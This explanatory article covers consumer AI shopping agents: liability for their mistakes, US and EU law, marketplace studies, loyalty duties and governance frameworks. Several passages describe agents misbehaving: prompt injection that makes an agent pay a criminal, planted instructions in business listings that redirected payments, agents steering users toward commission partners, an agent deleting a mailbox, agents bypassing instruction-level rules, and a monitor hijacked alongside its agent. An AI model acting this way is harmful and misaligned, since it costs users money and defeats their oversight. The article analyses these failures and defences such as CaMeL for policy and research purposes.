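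Unlike a relative, an agent sends pictures of the account to a company's servers, and one flaw in it can affect thousands of customers at once. These are good reasons for an agent to identify itself and for a shop to exclude one shown to be unsafe, but weaker reasons to exclude every agent the shop hasn't approved. Amazon also has a legitimate interest in protecting its advertising income, but doing so doesn't make a customer's account safer.

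### What would change for a subscriber

If Amazon wins, a person who pays $20 a month for an agent could use it only in shops that accept it. Before subscribing, they would need to check which shops have an agreement with the agent's seller. Meta already has partnerships with Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy, according to Mint. Small companies and free projects such as OpenClaw would probably find such agreements harder to get because they have less to offer a large shop.

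Shops could also charge for access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that the average purchase through Muse exceeds $200. A hypothetical 3% fee would be at least $6 on such a purchase. Four of these purchases in a month would bring the fees above the price of a $20 subscription, and the agent's seller could either pay them or pass them on to the customer.

If Perplexity wins, its customers could keep using the Assistant at Amazon without Perplexity breaking the hacking laws, but Amazon could still try to block the Assistant by technical means. The August ruling was already in force when Amazon shut out Muse. Companies selling agents might respond by making them harder to recognise, and shops might tighten their checks, which could also catch people shopping for themselves. An agent might suddenly stop working, even halfway through an order.

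A victory for Perplexity could also leave the customer with more responsibility. If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, the customer may also be the one who breaks Amazon's terms by using an agent there. Amazon's popup refers to those terms. Until the dispute is settled, a cautious subscriber can use the agent to compare products elsewhere and then place the Amazon order without it.

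## Who bears the loss when an agent buys, and whose interests it serves

A purchase can go wrong even in shops that accept agents. Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026, a user types, "Get me a ticket for the concert next Friday, up to $400." The user means 18 December, but the agent buys a $400 ticket for 11 December, and the shop doesn't give refunds. The purchase involved the user, the company that sells the agent, the payment company and the ticket shop. Under US rules and the usual contracts, the user will probably bear the whole loss, even though the agent made the mistake.

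An agent could also buy a ticket for the right date but pay $40 too much, for instance because the shop pays the agent's seller a commission. That loss is smaller, but the user may never find out about it.

### One-time cards and spending caps

Muse and Claude Duet can both pay through Link, a payment service owned by Stripe. According to Stripe, more than a million businesses accept Link, and at those businesses Muse charges a payment method the user has saved. For other shops, Link issues a single-use card number that works only for the approved purchase. In both cases, the user approves the total in the chat.

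PPC Land reported that an outside inspection of Muse's code found a mode in which the agent types card details into a shop's ordinary payment form. A one-time card number is especially useful in this mode because criminals who later steal the shop's records can't spend with it, and the shop can't use it to charge for a subscription the user never wanted.

The one-time card number doesn't block a purchase for the wrong Friday. The shop and the price are the same for both dates, so the purchase stays within the card's limits.

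A spending cap limits how much the user can lose. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* describes two ways to set one: the user can approve the amount of each purchase, or approve a budget and let the agent handle the rest. With a budget of $1,000, an agent could buy two wrong tickets before the cap blocked a third.

### What a signed mandate proves

A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised. Google announced a system of these mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop it. The signatures work like those that identify an agent to a website, and they also show whether anyone has changed the record since it was signed.

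AP2's first version had three types of mandate.

| Mandate | Main fields | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A description of the purchase in ordinary language; permitted shops and products; whether the item must be refundable; whether the user must confirm the final cart; an expiry time | The user, if the agent may buy later without asking again |
| Cart | The items, total price and payment options; the shop's name; an expiry time | The shop, which commits to the offer |
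| Payment | The total; the payment method; the shop; the time; a reference to the cart | The user, whose signature also covers the cart |

A user who is present at the purchase approves a particular cart, while one who wants the agent to buy a ticket overnight signs an intent mandate beforehand. In the first version, the concert date would be part of a plain-language description that the agent writes and the user confirms. How much a mandate helps in a dispute therefore depends on what it contains.

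| What the user signed | What it shows after the agent buys 11 December |
|---|---|
| A cart with a ticket for 11 December | The user approved the wrong date, perhaps without noticing |
| An intent mandate for "18 December" | The agent departed from its instruction |
| An intent mandate for "next Friday" | Very little, because either date could fit |
| An intent mandate for "11 December", which the agent wrote after misreading the chat | The agent followed the mandate; only the chat can show that it misread the request |

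A mandate is good evidence against some false claims. The shop can't add a second ticket and say the user agreed to it, and the user can't easily deny having approved the cart. But a signature doesn't prove what someone meant or how carefully they read what they signed. Even when a mandate shows that the agent ignored the date, a contract or a law still has to determine who pays.

The refund field could prevent this loss. Software can check whether a ticket is refundable more easily than it can work out which Friday someone means. If the user required a refundable ticket, the agent would have to find one or buy nothing. Refundable tickets often cost more, and some concerts don't offer them.

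### Contracts made by software

US law makes it difficult for the user to argue that no contract exists because they never agreed to 11 December. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract similarly isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

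Link users also agree to this directly. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 20 October, a user's agent counts as an electronic agent, and the transactions it starts or completes "are legally binding upon you". The definition includes agents that work through other software the user can't see or control.

Under UETA, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly and not have benefited from the purchase. This rule would suit a customer who types 11 tickets instead of one into an automated shop with no confirmation page. It fits the concert ticket example poorly, because the user's own agent made the error and most online shops show the order before taking payment.

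Ordinary contract law may also release a buyer if the shop knew, or had reason to know, of the mistake. A shop might suspect a mistake if a private customer ordered 100 tickets, but not if the order was for one ticket on an ordinary Friday.

Existing law already covers whether an agent's purchase can bind its user, so Anthropic went too far when it wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". The law offers much less guidance on who should compensate the user if the agent misunderstood them.

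### Why the bank may refuse a refund

The user could also ask the bank to treat the payment as unauthorised. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, limits what customers lose to unauthorised transfers, including those made with debit cards. The limit is $50 if someone steals a card and the customer reports the loss within two business days of discovering it. If that limit applied, the user would get back at least $350 of the $400.

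The ticket purchase probably doesn't qualify as an unauthorised transfer. Section 1005.2(m) defines that as a transfer that someone other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an access device (a card, code or other way into the account), until the consumer tells the bank that that person's transfers are no longer authorised. According to the official commentary, the exclusion applies even if a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

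It's unclear how these words apply to software, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's Assistant under a different law, the user initiated the payment. If the company that sells the agent initiated it, the user had probably given that company access. Either way, the bank has a strong argument that the payment was authorised, even though the date was wrong.

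A payment caused by prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose a malicious web page makes the agent buy a $400 gift card for a criminal. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. This favours the user, who didn't want the gift card and gained nothing from it. But the criminal never obtained the user's payment card details and only manipulated software that already had access, so a bank could argue that the exclusion still applies. A signed mandate for a concert ticket would at least help the user show that they had not requested a gift card.

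For credit cards, another federal rule, Regulation Z, generally caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. A user's permission can defeat a claim of unauthorised use here too, because the rule recognises implied and apparent authority as well as actual authority. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for something the shop didn't deliver as agreed, but the ticket shop delivered what the agent ordered.

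Users can disconnect an agent in their Link settings at any time, according to Stripe's *Privacy Center*. Someone who no longer trusts an agent should also tell their bank, because Regulation E's exclusion depends on whether they have notified it.

### What Link's terms and insurance cover

Stripe makes users responsible for their purchases and shops responsible for returns and refunds, with some exceptions, and generally doesn't intervene in disputes between them. It caps its own liability at $200, or at the price of the order if that is higher. But its terms define an order as a digital purchase marked "Sold through Link", so the cap for a concert ticket may be only $200. To recover anything from Stripe, the user would have to show that it had done something wrong, and its part in this purchase was to transfer the amount the user had approved.

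Link's purchase protection is more generous but mainly covers other problems. Meta advertises Muse as the first agent covered, with benefits for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns. Under Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), the programme covers eligible physical purchases and digital subscriptions for US residents, with separate coverage terms for Muse purchases. A concert ticket isn't clearly a physical purchase or a digital subscription, and it is unclear whether the Muse terms cover tickets or mistakes by the agent.

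The benefits could still help with other mistakes. If Muse orders shoes in the wrong size, for example, free returns may solve the problem. But paying with Link doesn't guarantee that a purchase is eligible. The insurers provide the cover, and Stripe owes the customer nothing if an insurer refuses to pay. Stripe can also end the programme at any time.

Customers may find it hard to tell how much they can claim. PPC Land found a Link help page with limits of £250 for returns, £500 for damage and £1,000 for a refund guarantee. These limits are in pounds, but Muse launched only in the United States, so they may not apply to its customers.

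The remaining party that could bear the loss is the company that sells the agent. Its terms of service might promise to compensate users, but software companies commonly use such terms to limit what they owe. Product liability law might offer another route. A seller could also promise to refund its agent's mistakes. If an agent buying $400 tickets bought the wrong one once in 1,000 purchases, refunds would cost the seller an average of 40 cents per purchase. Unlike a single user, the seller can spread this cost over all its customers and reduce it by improving the agent.

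A refund promise would also attract people who had changed their minds. A signed mandate would help, because the seller could pay automatically when a purchase contradicts it. The seller would still need to judge ambiguous instructions like "next Friday", perhaps by asking whether a careful human assistant would have checked the date.

### Bad choices without a conflict of interest

An agent can also lose its user money by choosing badly. Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, studied this in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents represent both customers and businesses. The customers wanted particular dishes from Mexican restaurants, or services from contractors, along with extras such as outdoor seating. Their agents could search, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. The researchers used two market sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses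 and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses, and ran each experiment five times.

The study measured each customer's gain from a purchase as its value to the customer minus the price paid. A purchase that met all the requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and one that missed any requirement was worth nothing. If a meal's average price was $20, an agent that paid $18 for one meeting every requirement would gain its customer $22. An agent that paid $15 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating would leave the customer $15 worse off.

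When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search did worse, and longer lists of results made their choices worse still. When the list grew from three businesses to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the drop might have been smaller at its usual settings.

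Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. They also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. This gave the fastest business an estimated 10- to 30-fold advantage, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold. These rates don't show how much customers lost, because a customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of several equally good offers. But if agents behave like this in real markets, a hotel could gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its price.

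Some businesses in the experiment also cheated, for example by claiming false awards or planting instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to manipulate, and planted instructions often redirected all their payments to the cheating business.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. No business in the experiment paid a commission to a customer's agent, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting interests. A user whose agent books an overpriced hotel therefore can't tell from the booking alone whether the agent favoured a partner or stopped looking too soon.

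### People with weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell or buy, and agents then negotiated for them in Slack, the office messaging program. The employees couldn't intervene in the negotiations or approve deals before the agents made them.

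Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods after it ended. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

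People with the weaker model got worse deals.

| Measure | Difference between the models |
|---|---|
| Number of deals | People with Opus made about two more |
| Price of the same item, by seller's agent | $2.68 higher with Opus than with Haiku |
| Price of the same item, by buyer's agent | $2.45 lower with Opus than with Haiku |
| Average price when Opus sold to Haiku | $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus |
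| Fairness rating, with 4 as fair to both sides | 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku |

Using the weaker model cost a buyer about 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People hardly noticed the difference. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Comparing what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The sample was small and many of the items were cheap, so this doesn't show that people can never tell a good agent from a bad one, but a person who sees only their own deal has little to compare it with.

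Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but Anthropic found that higher asking prices explained almost all of the difference. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues, so the results may not carry over to a negotiation with a car dealer. Most online shops also have fixed prices. But where agents do negotiate, a 12% disadvantage on a $400 purchase would cost the buyer $48, more than two months of a $20 subscription. If companies put weaker models in their free plans, poorer buyers may be the most likely to get bad deals.

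### A duty of loyalty

A human agent who buys a house for a client may not secretly take money from the seller to push up the price. This rule is part of the duty of loyalty, which the law imposes on people who act for others, such as lawyers and trustees. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, August 2026), proposes a similar duty for companies that develop or operate AI agents. The duty would fall on the companies because software can't be sued or pay damages.

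The brief proposes at least four obligations:

- companies must disclose referral fees and other commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions;
- their agents must not steer users toward the companies' own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- companies may use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use;
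- agents need the user's explicit consent for certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, because users may not see which options the agent rejected. Someone who reads "we may earn a commission" doesn't learn that a cheaper hotel with better reviews was available. They give Amazon's Alexa for Shopping as an example of a possible conflict of interest. They say Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether its profit margins and advertising relationships affect recommendations. Amazon has a reason to steer customers, but the example doesn't show that it does.

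According to the brief, courts probably would not create the duty on their own. Traditional agency law requires the client to directly control the agent's actions, and a subscriber doesn't have that control over an AI company. The brief calls for Congress to write the duty into law and apply it only to tasks that a user has delegated.

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, works with Stanford researchers on a project called Loyal Agents. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that "work for you" from agents that "work on you". The organisation worries that a company's agent could nudge people toward products with higher margins, hidden fees or worse contracts. It wants legal, technical and design guarantees, and says companies will need to prove that their agents are loyal.

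Such a duty would not return the $400 for the wrong ticket. Confusing two Fridays is a careless mistake rather than a disloyal one, so the user would need a duty of care or a refund promise to recover the money. The first version of the proposed duty might not cover the ticket shop's commission either, because Genasci Smith and colleagues suggest starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. This is more practical because companies there already have similar duties. Ordinary shopping and travel, where commissions are common, might have to wait.

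### Commissions and free agents

Meta has said it may earn money from what Muse buys. In September 2026, Axios reported that Muse had no advertising but that the company was exploring revenue from commerce. Mark Zuckerberg said in Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* that Meta would eventually "take a very small cut of whatever the transaction is", potentially from the businesses rather than the users. He expects Muse to pay for itself by helping people earn and save money.

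The best argument against a strict duty of loyalty is that running an agent costs money, and sellers who couldn't take commissions might have to charge everyone a subscription. A 1% commission on a $200 purchase would bring in $2, so ten such purchases a month would earn Meta as much as its $20 plan. Someone who can't afford that plan might reasonably prefer an agent with a small conflict of interest to no agent at all.

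The size of the conflict depends on how the commission works. Suppose an agent can book either of two equally good hotels, one for $400 and one for $440. The table uses invented rates.

| How the agent's seller earns money | What it gains if the agent books the $440 hotel | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed subscription | Nothing | To save computing power by searching less |
| $2 from every business for each sale | Nothing | To buy something rather than advise against it |
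| 1% from every business | 40 cents | The same, and a slight preference for higher prices |
| 10% from partner hotels, including only the $440 one | $44 | To favour partners |

The last arrangement is much worse for the user, who pays $40 more so that the agent's seller can earn $44. That extra $40 would cover two months of a $20 subscription, so the agent isn't really free. Zuckerberg's "very small cut" could resemble the 1% arrangement, but he didn't say whether every business would pay the same rate.

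The duty in the Stanford brief would allow all four arrangements if the company discloses its commissions and doesn't let them steer the agent against the user's interests. The objection is therefore strongest against a complete ban on commissions, which the brief doesn't propose. The duty could still reduce agent sellers' income, because some hotels pay 10% only to get bookings they would otherwise lose. It would affect a small uniform fee less, since businesses pay that fee for a completed sale and not for a better position in the agent's search. Businesses might raise prices to cover the fee, including for customers who don't use agents.

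A duty of loyalty would also need enforcement that doesn't depend on users suing. If an agent steered a million purchases and users overpaid by $5 on each, the total loss would be $5 million, but few people would sue over $5. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a similar point and add that users usually can't see the steering.

An auditor could test whether commissions affect an agent's bookings by giving it the same 1,000 hotel searches with commissions switched on and then off, and comparing the prices and the share of bookings that went to partners. The auditor would have to repeat each search several times because agents make different choices from run to run. The company that runs the agent would also have to cooperate, since only it can switch the commissions off.

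## Requirements proposed and laws in force

An auditor needs the seller's cooperation to compare an agent's bookings with and without commissions, and sellers must cooperate only where a contract or law requires it. Since 2023, companies, governments and researchers have published many recommendations for agents, but most are voluntary. The laws that apply to a $20 agent set few requirements for how a company must build it and mostly determine who is liable for harm after it occurs.

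### OpenAI's seven practices

OpenAI published recommendations for agents in 2023, before it had one on sale. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed that developers, the companies that deploy agents, and users should between them:

- test whether the agent can do the intended task reliably;
- block some actions entirely and require the user's approval for others;
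- give the agent cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money;
- show users what the agent did and how it reached its decisions;
- have a second AI system monitor the agent;
- make it possible to trace an agent to a responsible person or company;
- let the user stop the agent at any time.

Shavit and colleagues' main example is a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have kept control of purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or company should be accountable for every direct harm that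 would otherwise go uncompensated, but they don't say which one.

They also see problems with their own list. A prompt injection that hijacks an agent may also hijack the system monitoring it, because both read the same text. Stopping an agent can leave a job half done, so they suggest that the agent prepare for this. If a user stops an agent that has invited two of five people to a meeting, a script written beforehand could warn those two that the meeting may not take place.

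The largest gap in the seven practices, which the paper acknowledges, is that none covers securing agents against attackers who try to take them over. Preventing such takeovers has since become one of the hardest problems for anyone selling an agent that reads email.

### Singapore's framework applied to a $20 agent

Singapore has published a framework with much more detailed recommendations. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework and issued version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework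 For Agentic AI* explains.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is written for organisations that deploy agents, not for people who use them at home. But a company that sells a consumer agent also deploys it, so the recommendations can be used to test a product such as a $20-a-month agent that reads and sends its user's email and pays with a saved card.

The seller should first assess the risk. IMDA lists five factors that make a failure more harmful and five that make one more likely. Most of them raise the risk for this agent. It handles private data and may keep it between sessions, it can change things as well as read them, and it opens web pages and emails from strangers. Its mistakes are also hard to reverse. IMDA points out that an agent can easily reschedule a meeting it got wrong but can't take back an email to an outsider.

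A seller can still offer an agent for high-risk tasks by giving it less freedom for riskier actions. The automation company Dayos did this with its own IT requests, scoring each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The last column of the table applies the same criteria to a household.

| Dayos's criteria | Share of requests | What the agent may do | Household equivalent |
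|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Act once the person who made the request confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample | Add a calendar entry, label an email |
| Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Propose a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve | Order groceries, answer a customer |
| High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Nothing | Delete email permanently, give another app access to the mailbox |

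OpenAI lets dots delete things permanently once the user approves, so Dayos is stricter with its own agent than OpenAI is with its customers' agents. Dayos also has engineers who can judge a proposed fix, whereas a subscriber has to approve actions they may not fully understand.

IMDA next recommends giving the agent only the tools and data its task requires. As a rule of thumb, the agent's permissions should not exceed those of the person it works for. That rule stops an office employee who can't open the payroll from sending an agent to do it, but it doesn't restrict an agent in a private mailbox, because the owner may read and delete everything there.

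Narrow permissions that expire would protect a subscriber better, and IMDA recommends those too. Link's single-use card numbers already work this way, because each is valid for one approved purchase. Access to email usually lasts much longer. Under IMDA's recommendation, an agent that needed the mailbox to find a dentist's confirmation would lose access once it had moved the appointment.

IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and sending communications. Read literally, this means an agent should ask before sending any email. Claude Duet reportedly asks only about potentially sensitive messages, so it may fall short of the recommendation, though its users will get fewer approval requests.

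IMDA also suggests asking the user about unusual actions, such as a delivery route twice as long as normal. This could catch errors that a fixed spending threshold misses. If a user's grocery orders usually cost about $40, the agent should ask about a $90 order even though the amount is small. The technology company Tencent has a similar rule for its coding agent, which asks again when a command resembles one the user has approved but looks riskier. A personal agent could likewise ask again when the plumber's price rises from $200 to $350.

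If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should not take it. An agent that works overnight should therefore hold a purchase until the user wakes up, even if the price has risen by then.

IMDA wants organisations to check that approvals still work by tracking how long people take to decide and how often they reject or change an action. Quick decisions and few rejections may mean that people aren't reading the requests, but a low rejection rate can also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Suppose 2% of an agent's requests contain an error. An attentive user who catches 80% of the errors rejects 1.6% of the requests, while a tired user who catches 10% rejects 0.2%. Over a month of 100 requests, the attentive user would have a 20% chance of rejecting none, and the tired user an 82% chance. So the seller can't tell much from one person's rejections, though it could detect a decline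 across thousands of customers.

In software, IMDA prefers fixed limits to instructions, which the model may not follow. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses such limits for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives only reference codes, never salaries or bank details. An owner who has a $20 agent prepare the payroll can't build comparable checks alone and would depend on the seller for them.

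IMDA recommends that sellers test before release whether the agent completes its tasks, follows its rules, asks for approval when it should, and uses the right tools in the right order. It then recommends a gradual release, continuous monitoring and a review of later changes. Such a review would have compared the number of mistakes before and after OpenAI made dots less likely to ask again for permission they already had.

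Users should know what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they themselves are responsible for. IMDA suggests adding training for employees. A seller can't require subscribers to take a course, so a consumer product has to rely more on its default settings.

IMDA also applied the framework to OpenClaw in May 2026, three months after Summer Yue lost her email. It advised against installing the program on a main computer that holds sensitive data. It recommended enforcing approvals in the system, because an agent can bypass or "forget" a rule in its instructions. It also recommended testing the limits by attempting forbidden actions, and using several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent. Consumer companies are instead selling one agent with access to everything, because errands such as moving an appointment need several kinds of access at once.

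### Recommendations from industry, NIST and scientists

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* on 3 June 2026. Its recommendations match IMDA's on the main points, including minimal access, confirmation of irreversible actions, and limits that the model can't override. They cover attackers in more detail.

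One of its examples is CaMeL, a design that reduces the damage a malicious email can do even if the model treats its contents as true. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the time of a dentist's appointment to their partner. The system turns this request into a short program that finds the dentist's email, extracts the time and sends it to the partner's saved address. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules. A malicious email could put a false time in the message, but it couldn't add a recipient, because the address comes from the user's contacts.

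This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but it is harder to apply to open-ended errands, where the agent has to read a web page before it can decide what to do next. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that fixed limits alone may make an agent less useful than its users want, and suggests adding classifiers that detect attacks. It also notes that permissions that expire after each task interfere with recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day.

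The forum describes security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, toolmakers, websites and users. This is accurate, since each can prevent some failures, but the brief doesn't say who should pay when several of them could have prevented a loss, as with the plane ticket to Japan. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers asked how to keep people from approving agents' actions without reviewing them. The industry still had no answer three years later, when the forum warned that requests people click through could create an "illusion of oversight".

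The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still gathering evidence on the security of AI agents in March 2026, when Anthropic answered its request for information. Such a request doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. NIST's existing cybersecurity framework dates from 2014, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that it wasn't designed for agents, though it remains useful for the computers they run on. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but they can acquire legal weight if a contract or law refers to them, or if a court uses them to judge whether a company was careful.

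After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published a consensus on research priorities for AI safety, along with ten principles for agents. The contributors, who included Summer Yue, came from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. Under the principles, companies should give agents minimal access, make each one traceable, keep records that others can audit, test agents before release, protect them against attackers and keep groups of interacting agents stable. They should also check agents while they run, let people stop them, make their actions understandable and have humans oversee them. Most of the principles correspond to one of OpenAI's seven practices. The clearest additions are resistance to attackers and stability when many agents interact.

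Their report is not a policy document, and its principles are voluntary, like the other recommendations. The broad agreement among these recommendations is weaker evidence than it looks, because IMDA and the Frontier Model Forum both had people on the meeting's steering committee. The contributors concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

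### UK consumer law

On 9 March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. According to the guidance, a business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers.

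RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the CMA's guidance isn't binding. The guidance explains binding laws, including the Consumer Rights Act 2015 and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

A small business takes on this responsibility when it pays $20 a month for an agent. If a British shop has a dot answer its email, and the dot wrongly tells customers that they can't cancel an order, the shop is responsible. The 2024 Act allows fines of up to £300,000 even where that is more than 10% of turnover, so in theory a shop with a turnover of £300,000 could be fined a whole year's sales. The CMA recommends that someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's replies and that the business correct problems quickly, which adds to the cost of the subscription.

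Sellers of personal agents also have their own customers. In one of the CMA's examples, a service's agent asks people what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. An agent that looks for hotels does much the same, so in the UK its seller would probably have to disclose any commission from partner hotels. The duty of loyalty proposed at Stanford would go further and restrict steering customers towards those hotels.

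On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the UK regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, according to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). The four regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* emphasises that regulation should enable innovation.

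### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets different duties for different uses of AI, and only a few of those duties apply to an ordinary consumer agent.

- Under Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This protects the person who answers the phone at a garage as well as the subscriber.
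- Article 5 has banned certain manipulative techniques since February 2025, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Steering a user to a hotel that costs $40 more would probably not qualify.
- Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, protect them against attack and report serious incidents.

The last of these duties applies to the model, but many agent failures depend on the harness. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Deleting one person's inbox would probably not count, so a company could comply without reporting an accident like Yue's.

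The Act's stricter duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness. They include keeping logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system. An owner who has an agent rank job applicants could be putting it to a high-risk use, but one who has it book a dental appointment is not. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply.

### Product liability in the EU

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may matter more to someone whose agent has already done damage. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company can't avoid this liability through its terms of service, and the liability also covers free products supplied commercially.

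The directive provides compensation for only some kinds of damage. The table applies it to accidents and examples from earlier sections, as if they had happened in the EU with a product placed on the market after that date.

| Loss | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| $400 for a concert ticket on the wrong date | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A private mailbox that a company's agent permanently deleted | Yes, if a defect caused the deletion |
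| Jason Lemkin's business database | No, because he used the data professionally |
| A private mailbox that OpenClaw deleted | Probably not, because the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |
| A tax return that an agent sent to an attacker | Not by itself, though data protection law may help |
| An illness caused by a medication reminder on the wrong date | Yes, if a defect caused the error |

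The directive also addresses a recurring problem in the advertising cases, which is that only the seller has the records. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the seller to disclose relevant evidence. If the seller refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Sellers therefore have a reason to keep good logs, which may be their best defence.

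OpenAI opened dots to European users on 2 December, a week before the cut-off. An early version may therefore fall under the older rules, but an update that substantially changed the product would probably bring it under the new ones.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an agent buys the wrong ticket and the user sues, the seller can't defend itself by saying that the agent made its own decision.

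Under AB 316, the seller can still argue that it did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the user was partly at fault for writing "next Friday". The user still needs a legal basis for the claim, because AB 316 doesn't create one. The law covers those who use AI as well as those who build it, so an owner whose agent sends a customer a false invoice can't blame the agent either.

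### Bans, licences and liability

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and her co-authors argued in 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond the limits people set. They argue mainly that the risk to people grows as people give up more control. They point to 1980, when US warning systems falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and people averted a disaster by checking other sources. The case for keeping a person involved is strongest for errors like that, which are very rare and can't be undone.

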